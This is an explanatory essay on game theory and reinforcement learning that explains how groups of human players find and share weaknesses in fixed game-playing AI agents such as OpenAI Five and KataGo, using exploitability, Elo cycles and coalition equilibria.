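# How groups of people exploit AI systems that are strong on average

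## Average strength and exploitability: the basic ideas

Over four days in April 2019, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One human team beat it ten times in a row during those four days, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

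The two results are compatible. A win rate is an average over the opponents who happened to play, and ten losses in 7,257 games lower it by about 0.14 percentage points. A group that has found a line of play the program handles badly can therefore win repeatedly while barely changing the average. Researchers measure the size of such a weakness using a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Some of these ideas have several names.

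### Policies, training and ratings

A policy is the rule by which a player chooses actions from what it has observed. Berner and colleagues write it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may be partly random. A fixed agent keeps the same policy while others study and play against it. OpenAI Five was fixed during its public games. OpenAI had switched off its learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported, so every team played the same version. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes another fixed agent, which played an online strategy game on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings.

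Both programs learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%, while the Generals.io agent played only its current self. Each agent therefore practised the situations that arise between versions of one program. An off-distribution strategy leads the game into situations that were rare or absent in the agent's training. Most such strategies are bad, just as moving the king to the middle of the board on move five is usually a mistake in chess. They are a problem for the agent only when its replies are even worse. OpenAI (2019) did not know how well its program would handle off-distribution play, and announced the public games as a way to learn how far it "is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten".

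Average performance is the result an agent can expect against a stated population of opponents, so it depends on who is in that population. The Generals.io agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, a figure that combines 88.4% against humans whom the site rated below 80 with 69.6% against humans rated 100 or more. The same agent would have won less often on a ladder with more experts. Populations also change, partly in response to the agent. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which presents an agent for the board game Diplomacy, notes when discussing its own results that a highly exploitable policy may do well at first but poorly once people have adjusted to it.

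Ratings compress many results into one number per player. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, player A's expected score against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that researchers still use Elo for game-playing agents and for Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. But an Elo rating is relative to a pool of players. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged agents moved significantly when the researchers changed which other agents were in the pool.

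A single number also cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found one among eleven agents for competitive Pokémon. Over 100 games per pairing, agent A beat agent B 83 to 17, B beat agent C 83 to 17, and C beat A 62 to 38. B had the highest Elo rating of all eleven because it did well against most of the others, so choosing an agent by rating would have meant choosing one that lost 83 of its 100 games against A.

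### Exploitability

A best response is the policy that scores highest against fixed policies of the other players. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that an opponent that never changes its policy is just part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial, error and reward, can look for the best way to beat it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains if it alone changes its policy.

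In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's exploitability as that value minus what the policy earns against an opponent's best response. This is how much more than its equilibrium payoff a single opponent can earn by playing the best possible counter.

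In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each show a coin at the same moment. Even wins a penny if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny if they differ. If a program plays Odd and shows heads 60% of the time, Even's best response is to show heads every round. Even then wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average profit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round. The value of the game is zero, so the program's exploitability is 0.2. A program that shows heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that probability, the program loses nothing on average, even to an opponent who has read its code, because any choice Even makes matches half the time.

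The exploitable program can still have the better record. Suppose the people who play Even show tails 70% of the time. The 60% program then sees the coins differ in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of rounds and earns 0.08 pennies a round on average, while the 50% program averages zero. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that testing game agents against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that profit from those opponents' quirks but are themselves open to exploitation.

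For N players, Gray and colleagues take each player's best-response value minus that player's current value, and average over the players:

e(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π) ]

Here π is the full list of policies, vᵢ(π) is what player i expects to earn under it, πᵢ′ is any policy player i might switch to, and π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies, which stay fixed. The result is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if both players show heads 60% of the time, the coins match in 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of rounds, so Even earns 0.04 on average and Odd loses 0.04. Even would earn 0.2 by switching to all heads, a gain of 0.16. Odd would also earn 0.2 by switching to all tails, a gain of 0.24. The mean of the two gains is 0.2, which matches the earlier calculation. Some papers report the sum instead of the mean, usually under the name NashConv, which would be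 0.4 here. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking which one each paper uses.

The formula lets only one player switch strategies at a time. Coalition exploitability removes that restriction. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) defines it as the largest average gain per member that any allowed coalition can get by deviating together.

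Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a winning line of play is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly better at chess. They suggest estimating how hard the winning line is to find by how much training an exploiter needs. When the opponents are a group, this difficulty probably matters as much as the size of the loss, since a group can divide the work of searching.

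### Why a found exploit is only a lower bound

In a game as large as chess or Dota 2, nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train an exploiter, or recruit people to act as one, and record how well it does. Its score is a lower bound on the true exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any exploiter they find.

In games small enough to solve, researchers can measure how much exploitability a trained exploiter misses. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural-network exploiter against a player that chose its moves at random in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The exploiter reached a NashConv (a measure of exploitability) of 4.07, while the exact value was 4.74. Even in this simple case, it missed about a seventh of the available gain.

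A successful exploiter is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. Success shows that the agent is at least as weak as the exploiter found, but an exploiter that fails may have met a sound agent or may have been a poor exploiter, and its score alone doesn't show which. Angliss and colleagues trained an exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each of four training conditions, and every exploiter ended up winning about 100% of its games. A better exploiter could hardly raise that number, so the bound on each agent's weakness is tight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test in the fighting game Street Fighter, where an exploiter won 94% of its games against the top-rated agent from league training, a method that keeps a pool of rival agents to practise against. If that exploiter had won only 55%, the result would have shown that an exploiter could win at least 55%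 of the time, and a longer search might have found a better one.

### Kinds of game and kinds of coordination

How much a group can do to an agent depends on whose interests conflict. Generals.io, in which players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, has three modes. One against one is purely competitive, because whatever helps one player hurts the other. Two against two is a team game, in which allies win or lose together. The free-for-all is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two weaker players both benefit if someone stops the leader, but only the last player standing wins. Straka and colleagues trained and tested their agent one against one and left the other modes for future work, so we can't predict from its record how it would fare against two people who decide to eliminate it first.

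"Zero-sum" and "purely competitive" mean the same thing only when there are two sides. Diplomacy is a zero-sum game for seven players, but as Gray and colleagues point out, a player can hardly win without cooperating with some of the others.

People can coordinate against an agent in two ways, which call for different tests. Coordination in play means acting jointly within one game or encounter, as when two players in a free-for-all attack the same agent from opposite sides on the same turn. Coordination in search means sharing discoveries about an agent's weaknesses between games. Either can happen without the other, since chess players who cannot act together against a program during a one-on-one game can still publish the line that beat it, and two strangers can trap an agent between them without having read anything about it. The Dota 2 games involved both, because five teammates acted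 together in each match and players traded ideas on Reddit and Discord between matches. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that the community had "teamed up, cataloging every weakness", though he added that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

A group can exploit a fixed agent by sharing discoveries, because the agent plays the same policy against every opponent. Suppose, as an invented example, that each game has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing a reliable way to win. Someone who plays 20 games has about a 4% chance of finding it, so if 1,000 people each play 20 games and keep their results to themselves, roughly 39 will learn the method. If all 1,000 post their results to the same forum, the first discovery should come after about 500 games in total, or half a game per person, and then everyone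 will have the method. Until then, the agent could have a nearly perfect record.

Fixedness also helps people who coordinate during play. Once they have learned how likely the agent is to make each reply, they can assign roles in advance and rehearse the plan against the same agent they mean to beat. A fixed policy can still react within a game, since its input is the history of observations, but it will react the same way, or with the same probabilities, when the same partners return with the same plan. Fixedness is not a flaw in itself, though. The program that shows heads half the time is completely fixed, and a thousand people comparing notes on it would find nothing to exploit.

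## Why training on average play leaves rare strategies untested

Developers usually reward a game-playing agent for winning, averaged over the opponents it meets in training. Suppose an agent wins 99.5% of ordinary games but only 10% of games in which the opponent uses one particular tactic, and suppose the tactic turns up in 0.1% of training games. The agent's average win rate is then

0.999 × 99.5% + 0.001 × 10% = 99.41%

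A complete repair would raise the average to 99.5%, a gain of 0.09 percentage points. Improving ordinary play from 99.5% to 99.6% would raise it slightly more, so training on the average does little to favour the repair. But the agent wins just 10% of games against an opponent who always uses the tactic.

The weakness is also hard to detect from the average win rate. A developer would need about 54,000 games from each agent to distinguish the repaired one from the unrepaired one by overall win rate, with a gap of two standard errors. Ten games against the tactic itself would normally be enough, because the unrepaired agent would lose about nine of them.

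Tactics that need several players can be even rarer. If two opponents each have a 1% chance of making an odd move at a given moment and choose independently, both make it together 0.01% of the time, while two people who have agreed on the move make it together every time.

A program can still learn to counter a rare strategy if it sometimes encounters it in training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes how the developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that exposed a known weakness. KataGo then defended well against the original attack, although newly trained attackers still beat it. Over millions of games, even 0.08% provides a lot of practice, so rare tactics are less of a problem than those that never come up in training.

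In self-play the opponent is learning too, so if it stumbles on a tactic that wins 90% of the time, it will use that tactic more often and the agent will have to adapt. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore expect self-play to have found most of the easy exploits already. The remaining exploits are ones a copy of the agent is unlikely to try, perhaps because they take many precise steps and lose if any step goes wrong.

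Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, measured this effect in small games whose exploitability they could compute exactly. One was Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. Self-play reached low exploitability in the basic version. In a harder version, players had to walk across a grid to a particular square before each bid, with no time to spare, and forfeited if they didn't arrive. The card game's strategy was unchanged, but self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6 with a 10-step walk and learned essentially nothing with a 20-step walk. Agents did much better when training games could start from positions recorded in 1,000 games by a scripted player. That player bid at random, so its games taught no strategy and helped only by starting agents in positions they hadn't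 reached themselves.

### Cycles and ratings

Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If they meet equally often, each wins half its games, so all three have the same Elo rating, and the rating formula predicts even odds in every pairing. But each agent always loses to one of the others, so an opponent who knows which agent is playing can choose the agent that beats it.

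A game is transitive when better players beat worse ones without such circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here φ(v, w) is how well agent v does against agent w, for instance v's win probability minus one half. The function f gives each agent one rating, and c represents the wins and losses that cancel out in cycles. A single rating per agent can represent f but not c.

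The three Pokémon agents from the previous section show how large c can be. A scored 33 points above even against B, B scored 33 above even against C, and C scored 12 above even against A. Fitting ratings to these three results alone puts A 7 points above B and B 7 points above C. That leaves a cyclic part of 26 points in every pairing, so the ratings leave out most of what happened between these agents.

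*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that when a game has cycles, players' final ratings depend on who meets whom. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then A will look strong if it mostly plays B and weak if it mostly plays C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) finds that Elo also describes some transitive games badly, even though they have no cycles.

### When self-play reaches an equilibrium

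In a two-player zero-sum game, no tactic, however rare, gains anything against an agent that plays an exact equilibrium strategy. Self-play that converged to such an equilibrium would therefore solve the averaging problem, at least for a single opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that simple self-play relies on transitivity. Each new version learns to beat the last one, in the hope that it will also beat all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it but loses to the one before that. Changing the policy gradually doesn't necessarily help. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that when two learners from a broad family adapt to each other in a zero-sum game, their policies almost always return arbitrarily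 close to where they began, infinitely often.

One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of all previous ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if training starts with rock and switches to a new throw when two are equally good, the first six policies are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors. A player who picks one of these six at random before each game loses at most 1/6 of a point a game on average against any opponent, while a player who uses the same one every time can lose a whole point. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exploitability of this average falls to zero as the process continues. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a developer who deploys just the newest network doesn't get it.

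Another remedy penalises the latest policy for moving away from a reference policy, so that the latest policy itself converges. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares two such methods. Regularised Nash Dynamics periodically resets the reference and provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent keeps the reference fixed and is only guaranteed to reach a nearby equilibrium in which players act slightly at random, which leaves some exploitability.

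These methods can work well in practice. Rudolph and colleagues ran about 7,000 training runs on five games, each with millions of situations a player could face but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make a policy more likely to choose actions that led to good results, did best once the researchers had tuned them and given them more randomness than usual. More elaborate methods based on fictitious play and related algorithms did not beat them. The researchers caution that four of the five games were fairly similar and that every run stopped at 10 million steps.

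The size of games like Go is the main obstacle to relying on the theory. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that policy gradients with suitable regularisation get within any chosen distance of equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. Go has about 10^172 states, by the estimate Wang and colleagues use, so even one operation per state is infeasible. A neural network has to generalise from the tiny fraction it visits, and the proofs don't establish how well it will play in the rest. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in Go programs with two quite different network designs. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives the agent little reason to explore.

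### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

One argument is that all this should matter less as agents improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people like to play are shaped like a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. Terrible players lose to everyone and the best players beat nearly everyone, so most of the cycles are in the middle. An agent that became strong enough would therefore be above most of the cycles.

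"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top can be enormously wide. The proof uses players who spend their opening moves signalling an identity number to each other, then win or lose on purpose according to a table. If they can signal n bits before the result is settled, they can produce any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, including a single cycle through all of them. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies belong in the middle of the top because nobody who is trying to win plays like this.

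The evidence for the narrow upper part comes from experiments. For several games on small boards, such as 3 × 3 Go, the researchers played roughly 1,000 search programs of varying strength against one another and found fewer cycles among the stronger ones. Their StarCraft II data came from the 900 agents of one training league, and they note that the data describe that league more than the game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same pattern in one billion human games, with most cycles at middling ratings, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *Game Arena* (2026) reports a ranking of language models with no cycles, based on 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion.

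Rankings are less consistent in professional tennis. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) reports cycles in 12.4% of men's and 13.9% of women's groups of three players who had all played each other. The figure would be 25% if a coin toss decided who led each head-to-head record and 0% if players followed a perfect ranking, so tennis is about halfway between the two. Some of these cycles are probably due to luck, because many pairs have played each other only a few times.

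A more basic problem, which Balduzzi and colleagues raise, is that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. Most of the studies above sampled players who were trying to win in general or, in the board-game experiments, to lose in general. The StarCraft II league was an exception because it included agents trained to exploit others in the league, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that cycles began to appear as those agents joined. A player who loses to most people but specialises in beating one program would be unlikely to appear in human records or in a field of general players. Wang and colleagues trained such a player against KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs.

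I think the two positions are compatible, because they concern different things.

Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into clusters and prove that each cluster, played as a mixture, does at least as well as any cluster below it. A weak strategy may still beat one strong strategy, as long as the rest of the strong cluster makes up for the loss. A deployed agent is usually a single policy, so it has no other strategies to make up for such a loss. Czarnecki and colleagues also allow that cycles may hurt learning algorithms more than they hurt people, and mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five.

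### What people find by pooling their games

If each game has a 0.1% chance of revealing an exploit, the chance that at least one of n games reveals it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

For a group that shares its results, like the forum users in the previous section, n is the total number of games its members play. At 3,000 games, the chance that at least one member finds the exploit is about 95%, and the whole group can then use it.

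When players share the tactic, the agent also meets it more often. If a fraction q of opponents use it, the agent from the start of this section wins 99.5 − 89.5q per cent of its games. Its win rate is 99.41% at the training frequency of 0.1%. With the agent unchanged, that rate falls to 90.6% if a tenth of opponents adopt the tactic and to 54.8% if half do.

The formula assumes that games are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Several things can break this assumption:

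- People repeat each other. If the 3,000 games contain only 100 different ideas, each tried 30 times against an agent that always replies the same way, there are really only 100 chances, and the probability falls to about 10%.
- Nobody knows the true rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has no exploit of this kind and a 50% chance that each game has a 0.2% chance of revealing one. The average is still 0.1% a game, but the probability of a find in 3,000 games is about 50%, and more games will hardly raise it.
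- Players may not recognise or report what they have found. If only half the discoveries reach the group, the probability is 78%.
- The developer may change the agent partway through, which can make earlier findings useless.

Cooperation can also push the probability above 95%. A group can divide up the openings to waste fewer games, and one player can build on another's near miss. Something like this happened in Go. Tseng and colleagues report that online players found further versions of a known weakness in KataGo, and the developer added them to KataGo's training. Nobody seems to have measured how much sharing sped up the players' search.

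### Wider training and its limits

Training agents in more situations and against more kinds of opponent often helps. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separately trained ten pairs of agents to cook together in a simple kitchen game. In one layout, agents scored 163 with their own training partner but only 59 with partners from other pairs. The researchers then started training games from positions that had come up when they mixed the pairs, without training agents from different pairs together. Scores with unfamiliar partners rose to 140, so much of the original failure came from unfamiliar positions. In harder layouts, where partners had to work out hidden information from each other's behaviour, training from more positions wasn't enough.

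Training against varied opponents has a similar effect, but it can weaken play against some opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares ways of training agents for a card game. The version that kept playing a large share of its games against fixed opponents did best against all four outsiders: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. It came near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), also about a card game, agents that practised against a pool of their earlier versions won 40.6% of games against the toughest scripted opponent, while agents that practised only against their current selves won 43.5%. The paper suggests that the pool might help with longer training.

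Developers can also choose training opponents and environments that expose an agent's weaknesses. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that draws opponents from a pool of past versions and favours those the agent still struggles against. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, varies the opponent and the environment together, picking the combinations on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. The thesis also uses this idea to test a strong football-playing agent. A program searched 160 regions of the pitch for starting positions from which some other agent would have done much better, and the range it found revealed errors such as mistakes over offside. A separate search of this kind is useful because, as *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality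 Diversity* (2026) notes, self-play is designed to find the most robust strategy, not every way to beat a given opponent.

Training tasks that look more varied may not teach an agent more varied skills. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines language models that train on questions they generate themselves. The questions can look different while exercising the same reasoning skills, and training can drift back to old kinds of question from one round to the next. *GameSmith* (2026) trained language models by self-play on a large set of synthesised games, and they beat models trained on three games when both played 54 unfamiliar variants. But the first group was already ahead before self-play, having learned from examples of play in the synthesised games, so self-play on more varied games may not explain its lead.

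Changing where training games start can introduce a weakness. Lanier and colleagues built a small game in which one player must guess what the other has done. When every training game started from a recorded position, the agent learned the wrong odds for that guess, and its exploitability settled above 0.7. They largely fixed this by starting half the games normally and telling the agent which type of start each game had.

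Czarnecki and colleagues show that if the training population contains every strategy in one cluster, any new agent that beats them all must belong to a higher cluster. In their experiments on small games, training cycled through strategies until the population passed a critical size, and then usually reached the best strategy. Finding that size in advance for a large game would require searching the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly, without a population.

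## Game theory: why safety against each opponent is not safety against a group

An exact equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent's safety in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a game with three or more players. At an equilibrium, no player gains by changing policy alone, but two players who change together may both gain, and the agent may lose as a result.

### A coin game for three

Ann, Ben and a program each choose heads or tails at the same moment. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays.

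Suppose all three players choose at random. Each is the odd one out in a quarter of rounds, losing 2, and matches exactly one other player in half of rounds, gaining 1, so everyone averages zero. Ann can't improve on this by herself. If she always shows heads, she loses 2 in the quarter of rounds when the others both show tails and gains 1 in the half when they show one head and one tail, so she still averages zero. The program's strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, and no single opponent can exploit it.

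Now Ann and Ben agree to both always show heads. The program shows tails half the time and pays 2 whenever it does, so it loses 1 a round on average, while Ann and Ben gain 0.5 each. They need to know only that the program will keep choosing at random. They don't need to communicate during the game or conceal anything.

A program that adapted would start showing heads and lose nothing. But adapting helps only if Ann and Ben can't predict what the program will do. Suppose it copies whatever they showed in the previous round. Once they work this out, they can switch together between heads and tails each round, and the program will be the odd one out every time. It then loses 2 a round, twice as much as the program that chose at random.

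Ann and Ben can also make adapting useless. Before the game, they toss a coin many times and each keep a list of the results. In every round, they both show the next result on the list. The program can predict that they will match but not which side they will show, so it differs from them half the time whatever it does, and loses an average of 1 a round. If it chooses at random, it loses 1 on average when Ann and Ben match and gains 1 when they don't, so it never does worse than this. An average loss of 1 a round is therefore the best result the program can guarantee, and no amount of training could make it safe from this pair.

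The pair's plan depends on sharing the coin. Suppose instead that Ann shows heads with probability a and Ben with probability b, that they randomise separately, and that the program knows both numbers. The program's average earnings are

- 3a + 3b − 4ab − 2 if it shows heads
- a + b − 4ab if it shows tails

Whatever a and b are, at least one of these is zero or more, so the most Ann and Ben can guarantee themselves is zero. For example, if each shows heads 75% of the time, they fail to match in 37.5% of rounds, and the program earns an average of 0.25 a round by always showing heads.

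| What Ann and Ben do | Result for a program that always chooses at random | Result for a program that knows their odds and replies as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Toss separate fair coins | 0 | 0 |
| Always show heads | −1 | 0 |
| Follow a secret shared list | −1 | −1 |

*Continuous Guts Poker and Numerical Optimization of Generalized Recursive Games* (Buck, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same game with three choices instead of two. A pair with a shared list then takes 4/3 a round from the third player (the paper gives 2/3 because of an arithmetic error), while a pair without one can again guarantee only zero. If the odd one out collects from the others instead of paying them, the list matters much less, since the pair can guarantee 2/3 a round with it and 1/2 without it.

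A shared list helps only against a target that responds to the pair's odds. Mixing several plans earns an average of what those plans would earn separately, so against a fixed policy the best single plan does at least as well as any mixture. People who face a fixed agent have to agree on what to do, but they don't have to be unpredictable.

### What coordination is worth to a team

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied the general version of this problem in 1997. A team whose members all receive the same payoff plays against one adversary, who receives the opposite. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members agree in advance on the odds each will use but then randomise separately. They choose the odds that give the best result against the adversary's most damaging reply:

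v = max over s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ of [ min over aₙ of U(s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, aₙ) ]

Here n is the number of players including the adversary, sᵢ is the set of probabilities that member i uses, aₙ is the adversary's action, and U is the team's expected payoff. In a second version, the team also has a correlation device, meaning anything that works like Ann and Ben's list. The team can then choose any probabilities for its members' combined actions.

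Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, define the price of uncorrelation as the team's value with a correlation device, such as a shared list of random actions, divided by its value without one. They prove that if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each of the n players, including the adversary, has m actions, this ratio never exceeds m^(n−2). One game that reaches this limit gives the team a payoff of 1 if every member and the adversary choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. With a shared list, the members all choose the same random action and win with probability 1/m. If they randomise separately, they win with probability 1/m^(n−1). When every player has ten actions, a team of four wins one game in 10 on average with the list and one in 10,000 without it.

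Ann and Ben's game also reaches the limit. Their combined payoff in a round ranges from −1 to 2. If we rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, the 0 they can guarantee separately becomes 1/3 and the 1 they can guarantee with the list becomes 2/3, a ratio of 2.

With two members and two actions, the team's payoff in the matching game is 1/2 with a shared list and 1/4 without one. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) uses this game to show that agents with entirely separate policies can't reach the coordinated result, however well they train. Its real-world examples include poker players who agree on tactics beforehand and split the winnings. Members who haven't agreed on anything can do even worse. If both show tails while the adversary shows heads, the team gets nothing, and neither member can improve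 the result alone. This is also a Nash equilibrium, so in this game agreeing on the odds can raise the team's payoff from 0 to 1/4, and sharing a list then doubles it to 1/2.

Teams that cannot correlate their actions usually lose far less than the worst case allows. Basilico and colleagues tested this in games with random payoffs, using teams of two to four and up to 150 actions per player, with 100 games of each size. For teams of two, the average ratio of the team's value with correlation to its value without fell to about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. It was still close to 1 for teams of four. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers could only approximate the value without correlation from below. In games modelled on price competition between firms, however, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of possible prices grew. Random payoffs rarely require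 team members to match their actions exactly, so the averages are probably a poor guide to games designed around teamwork.

When a game has several moves, team members may also be able to talk while they play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) shows how much this can help, using a game in which the adversary secretly picks one of several options. One team member, a spy, sees the choice but can't act on it, and the team wins only if all the other members name the right option. With ten options and two members besides the spy, the team always wins if the spy can talk to them during the game. If they can only share a list of answers beforehand, they win 10% of the time, and if they must guess separately, 1%. In random games, however, the paper found that the loss from lacking communication was "extremely small".

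Unlike the list, the spy still helps against a fixed adversary. If the adversary picks at random, a pair wins 10% of games whether it uses a list or always names option one. Only a message from the spy can raise that to 100%. Free communication also makes the team's best plan easier to compute. Celli and Gatti give a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. When the team can coordinate only beforehand, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

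### Equilibria meant to withstand coalitions

In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium, called a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can make all its members better off by switching to a joint plan while everyone else plays as before. Random play in the coin game is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because Ann and Ben both gain if they always show heads.

Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who cooperates even occasionally would do better by always defecting, so mutual defection is the only outcome that withstands individual changes. But the two players would each gain 0.4 by switching from mutual defection to cooperation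 together. No outcome withstands both individual and joint changes, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium.

Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston relaxed the definition in 1987. Their coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing agreements, which no smaller group within the coalition would want to break. Mutual defection passes this test because two players who agreed to cooperate would each want to defect.

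Even so, some games with three players have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In one that Liu and colleagues adapt from the 1987 work, three players divide five coins by each voting for a ranking of all three. If at least two votes agree, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none. If no two votes agree, nobody gets anything. Whatever strategies the players use, the one with the lowest expected payoff averages less than two coins, and the one with the second lowest averages less than three. Both can therefore gain by voting for a ranking that puts them in the top two places. That agreement is self-enforcing, but the player it leaves out can then offer a better deal to whichever partner is getting two coins, and the cycle can continue without end.

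### Measuring the gain from acting together

Since perfect stability may be impossible, Liu and colleagues measure how far an arrangement falls short of it. Their coalition exploitability, the largest average gain per member, is

max over S in 𝒮, and over â_S, of (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} E[ Uᵢ(â_S, a₋S) − Uᵢ(a) ]

𝒮 is the list of coalitions the analyst wants to consider, and S is one of them, with |S| members. Normally the players' actions a follow the policies under test. The coalition replaces its part of a with a joint action â_S, while everyone else's actions, a₋S, stay the same. Uᵢ is player i's payoff. If 𝒮 contains only single players, the result is the largest gain available to any one of them.

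Random play in the coin game has an exploitability of 0 and a coalition exploitability of 0.5. For mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the values are 0 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues show that the Prisoner's Dilemma players can lower their coalition exploitability by letting a coin decide which of them defects in each round. Each then averages 0.5. A player who always defects gets 0.6 if the other follows the coin, and two players who always cooperate also get 0.6 each. Exploitability and coalition exploitability are therefore both 0.1.

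The formula assumes that everyone outside the coalition keeps the same strategy. Human players would often change theirs, but the assumption holds exactly for an agent with a fixed policy.

Averaging the gains also assumes that members can share their winnings. In one of the paper's games, three drivers choose between a slow road worth 0.25 and a fast road worth 1.5 minus 0.5 for each driver on it. When two drivers take the fast road, they get 0.5 each. If one of them moves to the slow road, that driver gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. The pair gains an average of 0.125 per member, which counts towards coalition exploitability, but the driver who moved is worse off unless the other pays them enough to make up the loss. The same move would not rule out a strong Nash equilibrium, because one member loses.

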